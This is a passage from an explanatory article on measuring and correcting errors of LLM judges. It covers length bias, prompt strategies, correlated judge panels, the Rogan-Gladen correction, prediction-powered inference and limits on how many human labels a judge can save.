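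This method needs no human ratings, but somebody still has to decide that the two versions are equally good. That was easy for Xu and colleagues because they wrote the extra clauses to contain no information. It is harder with ordinary answers, where a longer version may explain something the reader needs. The estimate also applies only to the kind of lengthening tested, since a judge such as GPT-4o-mini can reward one kind and penalise another.

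### Correcting by assumption

Without paired versions, statistical software can still produce an estimate of c if the researcher supplies a *prior*, an assumption about which values are likely before seeing the data. Xu and colleagues use a prior in which quality is unrelated to length, so the fitted model attributes most of the length-related variation in apparent quality to bias. In the example above, a prior with a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 3.2 for bias would assign 0.83 of the gap to bias and 0.17 to quality, whichever account was true.

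The correction works well when its assumption holds. In the tests with true and false statements about the Moon and similar subjects, the researchers had made elaboration independent of quality, as the correction assumes. With the correction, five cheap judges identified 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers, with Llama-3.1-8B rising from 50% to 82%. Most of the stronger judges had already found all the best answers, so they could not improve. Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred terse answers, fell from 93% to 87%.

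The correction does harm when longer answers really are better, as on SummEval. On Nectar, a collection of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, it lowered the share of top answers that the judge identified from 58% to 52%. In simulations, it did harm once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold of 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up. An evaluator can't calculate this correlation without knowing the answers' quality.

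Xu and colleagues therefore propose a test that uses a few trusted comparisons, from people or a much stronger judge. The evaluator applies the correction only if the corrected ranking matches these comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected one. With ten or more trusted comparisons, no harmful correction passed the test on 60 sets of answers, although the true rate of harmful corrections passing could still be as high as 6%. The test was also very strict. With 40 trusted comparisons, the correction passed in only 59% of cases where length was unrelated to quality.

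### Better prompts

Changing the prompt avoids having to estimate the bias. Soumik compared a plain prompt with eight other strategies, including swapping the order, scoring five criteria, reasoning step by step, showing a reference answer and taking majority votes. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human labels. The combined strategy asks for criteria scores and reasoning, runs in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ.

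| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, reasoning only | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |

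The combined strategy clearly helped three judges on MT-Bench but lowered Llama's score on LLMBar by 13 points. The difference probably comes from ties, which can be right on MT-Bench but are always wrong on LLMBar, where one answer is better. Swapping the order alone lowered accuracy on LLMBar for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11 points.

Soumik needed human labels to find this out. An evaluator without labels would have to guess whether the material is more like MT-Bench or LLMBar. Step-by-step reasoning looks safest, since it didn't lower agreement for any judge on either benchmark. It also weakened the preference for Markdown, though only from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude. None of the strategies reduced the preference for length in every judge.

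### Agreement among several judges

Several judges can supply information about each other's errors, at least in principle. In 1979 Dawid and Skene introduced a method that estimates each rater's error rates from the pattern of agreement among them, without knowing any of the right answers. In a simplified version, each judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, and two judges with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree with probability

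a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Three judges form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. If each pair agrees 68% of the time, one solution is that every judge is 80% accurate. An accuracy of 20% fits equally well, so the method also has to assume that the majority is usually right.

The equation holds only if the judges' errors are independent once we know the true label. Three judges that always made the same mistakes would agree 100% of the time, and the method would estimate their accuracy at 100%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that judges are unlikely to be independent, because they have overlapping training data, similar architectures and often the same prompt template.

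Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far from independent they are. Nine judges from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left the matter open. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and the majority label served as the right answer. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

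k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.39 ≈ 2.6 votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, found much the same for 21 combinations of model and prompt, which were worth about 2.6 votes. The error correlation there was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between families, so a new model family adds more than a new prompt, but not a great deal more.

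Kohli's panel labeled 72.0% of the pairs correctly by majority vote, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting votes by accuracy closed at most 11% of such gaps. Some of the errors may be defensible readings, because people disagreed strongly on a third of the pairs, but human disagreement explained only 7% to 14% of the gap.

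When all nine judges gave the same label, it was wrong 9% of the time. A measure of uncertainty based on how the votes split can't flag these errors because, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out, it is zero whenever the panel is unanimous. Models that allow for dependence between judges can help when some judges err together, but not when they all make the same error, because there is then no disagreement to analyse.

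The best single judge matched the panel on the first dataset, at 71.8%, and beat it on a second, at 84.2% against 77.7%. But an evaluator without labels doesn't know which judge is best. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the first dataset, so the panel was a better choice than a judge picked at random.

### Screening judges without labels

Label-free checks are more useful for rejecting bad judges than for approving good ones. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tested five judges for a chatbot that coaches dental hygiene students. The researchers looked for missing or constant scores, compared locally run judges with commercial ones, tested for favouritism towards related models, and checked whether the choice of chatbot depended on the judge. The checks found chatbot answers that were cut off, and reports of hallucination from one judge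 that no other judge supported. No dental expert had graded the answers, and the researchers present the checks as a way to save experts' time before a proper validation.

According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google's recent guidance recommends a simpler check, which is to score the same output several times and treat large swings as a sign that the rubric is ambiguous. This detects inconsistent judges but not consistently biased ones, and the guidance also calls for a comparison with human experts.

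Planted errors are more informative because the evaluator knows the right verdict in advance. For example, an evaluator could change a dose in a sound medical answer from 5 mg to 50 mg and see whether the judge prefers the original. Xu and colleagues' false statements about the Moon and the answers that Soumik cut short both work this way.

A judge that misses planted errors is clearly unfit for the task, but catching them is not enough, because a judge can detect one kind of defect and miss others. In Soumik's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro always preferred the complete answer to the truncated one but also strongly preferred needless elaboration. Errors that models make on their own may also be harder to spot than planted ones, especially if the judge would have made the same mistake.

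### Correcting a pass rate with gold labels

Gold labels let an evaluator measure how often the judge is wrong and adjust the result. Suppose the judge gives each answer a pass or a fail. Its *sensitivity* is the share of good answers that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of bad answers that it fails. If a proportion t of the answers are good, the judge's pass rate q consists of the good answers that it rightly passes and the bad ones that it wrongly passes:

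q = t · sensitivity + (1 − t)(1 − specificity)

Solving for t gives the true pass rate:

t = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating a disease's prevalence from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for judges and supply confidence intervals.

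Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 80% of a model's answers. The true share of good answers is then 0.50/0.65 = 77%. If the specificity were 0.50, the share would be 0.30/0.45 = 67%. Two models can therefore have the same raw score of 80% while their true shares of good answers differ by 10 points, if the judge passes a larger share of one model's bad answers.

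Lee and colleagues tested the formula on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used a random tenth of the votes to estimate the judge's error rates and the rest to check the result, and repeated this 100 times. The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the formula removed most of the bias. But the corrected estimates had wide confidence intervals, spanning 18 to 27 percentage points.

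These intervals are wide partly because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This number is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. An error of 1 point in the numerator changes the result by about 1.5 points when this number is 0.65, and by 10 points when it is 0.10.

### Prediction-powered inference

A second method, *prediction-powered inference*, estimates the judge's average error directly. The judge scores a large number of answers, and people label a small random sample of them. The estimate is

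(judge's average over the large set) + (average of gold label minus judge's verdict over the sample)

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. In a labelled sample of 200, the judge passes 164 and people pass 156. The judge's pass rate is 4 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 76%. The method also works with numerical scores, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that for pass/fail verdicts its estimate is correct on average for any number of labels.

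A refined version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are only loosely related to the gold labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that with the best weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the gold labels alone. The table applies the published variance formulas to the judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, assuming 200 randomly chosen gold labels and an unlimited number of verdicts.

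| Method | 95% margin of error | Equivalent number of gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | ±5.8 points | 200 |
| Correction formula | ±6.2 points | about 180 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.5 points | about 330 |
| Same, with the best weight | ±4.3 points | about 380 |

The correction formula does slightly worse here than averaging the 200 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where none of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, made the formula more precise than human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier task for judges, the formula was more precise than human labels alone when GPT-4.1-mini was the judge.

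An advantage of the correction formula is that it can use labels from a different set of answers than the one being evaluated. Prediction-powered inference is biased if, for example, 70% of the labelled answers are good but only 50% of the new ones are, because the judge's average error depends on the mix. Sensitivity and specificity describe good and bad answers separately, so they may stay the same when the mix changes. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the correction formula remained unbiased under such a shift, but the other methods did not.

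Both methods also depend on how people choose which answers to label. If they label only suspicious or borderline cases, the correction would tend to misstate the judge's overall error, because the judge probably makes more mistakes on those cases than on others. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) includes this practice in its simulations as a realistic departure from random sampling. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) instead proposes that people rate more of the answers whose human ratings are hard to predict from the judge's. Because the evaluator sets each answer's chance of selection in advance, the calculation can compensate for the uneven sampling.

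### When the judge treats two models differently

An evaluator could measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them in the correction formula for every new model, without collecting more labels. This assumes that the judge has the same error rates for all models, which is doubtful because judges can favor their own outputs and accept persuasive wrong answers.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the shortcut on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered multiple-choice questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

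| Method | Biology (true lead +4.8) | Maths (true lead +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

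In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the raw verdicts put it well behind Qwen, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it further behind. Sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference gave the right winner, but it overstated the lead and its interval did not contain the true value.

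Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model, and the difference between models, as a warning of such failures. This would have given a warning in biology. In maths, the difference was small enough to be chance, yet the shared formula still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically equal. A small difference therefore doesn't make the shared formula safe to use, and an evaluator comparing two close models needs labels for both.

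### How many labels can a judge save?

The value of a judge's verdicts depends on ρ, their correlation with the gold labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that for pass/fail verdicts and n randomly chosen gold labels, no unbiased method can achieve more than the precision of

n / (1 − ρ²)

gold labels, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Weighted prediction-powered inference reaches this limit. In the example above, ρ² is 0.47, which is why 200 labels were worth about 380.

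Their main result is that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model it grades answers correctly. Such a judge reduces the number of gold labels needed by at most half.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge makes 100 mistakes. If the judge misses some of the 100 wrong answers, the rest of its mistakes are correct answers that it fails. It therefore fails as many correct answers as wrong ones, so a fail verdict is right only half the time. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers and also fails 100 correct ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each gold label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. In the worst case, the judge passes everything. It still agrees with the gold labels 90% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information and save no labels.

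This result is even less favourable to the correction formula when combined with Lee and colleagues' variance formula. With randomly chosen labels, the correction formula is more precise than the labels alone only if ρ² exceeds 0.5, and a judge that is no better than the model can't meet that condition.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the gains were usually smaller than the limit. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts never doubled the value of the expert labels for any of the six models. On MMLU, a judge more than doubled their value only when a leading model graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat, but still did not double the labels' value when Llama-3.1-405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5.

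These judges date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones can also be weak substitutes for people for predicting preferences. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 matched 68.34% of 39,716 human choices between chatbot answers, excluding ties. For a model that wins half its comparisons and a judge that errs equally in both directions, this gives a ρ² of 0.13. Unlimited verdicts from GPT-5.2 would then improve an estimate only as much as about 15% more human labels would. *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, similarly found that GPT-4o-mini passed so many bad answers that large numbers of its verdicts couldn't replace even a modest number of human ones.

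The limit rests on several assumptions that an evaluator can sometimes avoid. One is that the method is unbiased. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a small bias to reduce noise. They estimate the true failure rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a range that is plausible given the gold labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. When they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence, the error fell by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, and the gains were largest when labels were scarce.

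A judge can save far more labels when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when the model being evaluated is weaker than the judge. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on label savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of four, and with a tenth as many mistakes it rises to twenty. This helps least when evaluating the newest models, because they make few mistakes and a judge that makes far fewer is hard to find.
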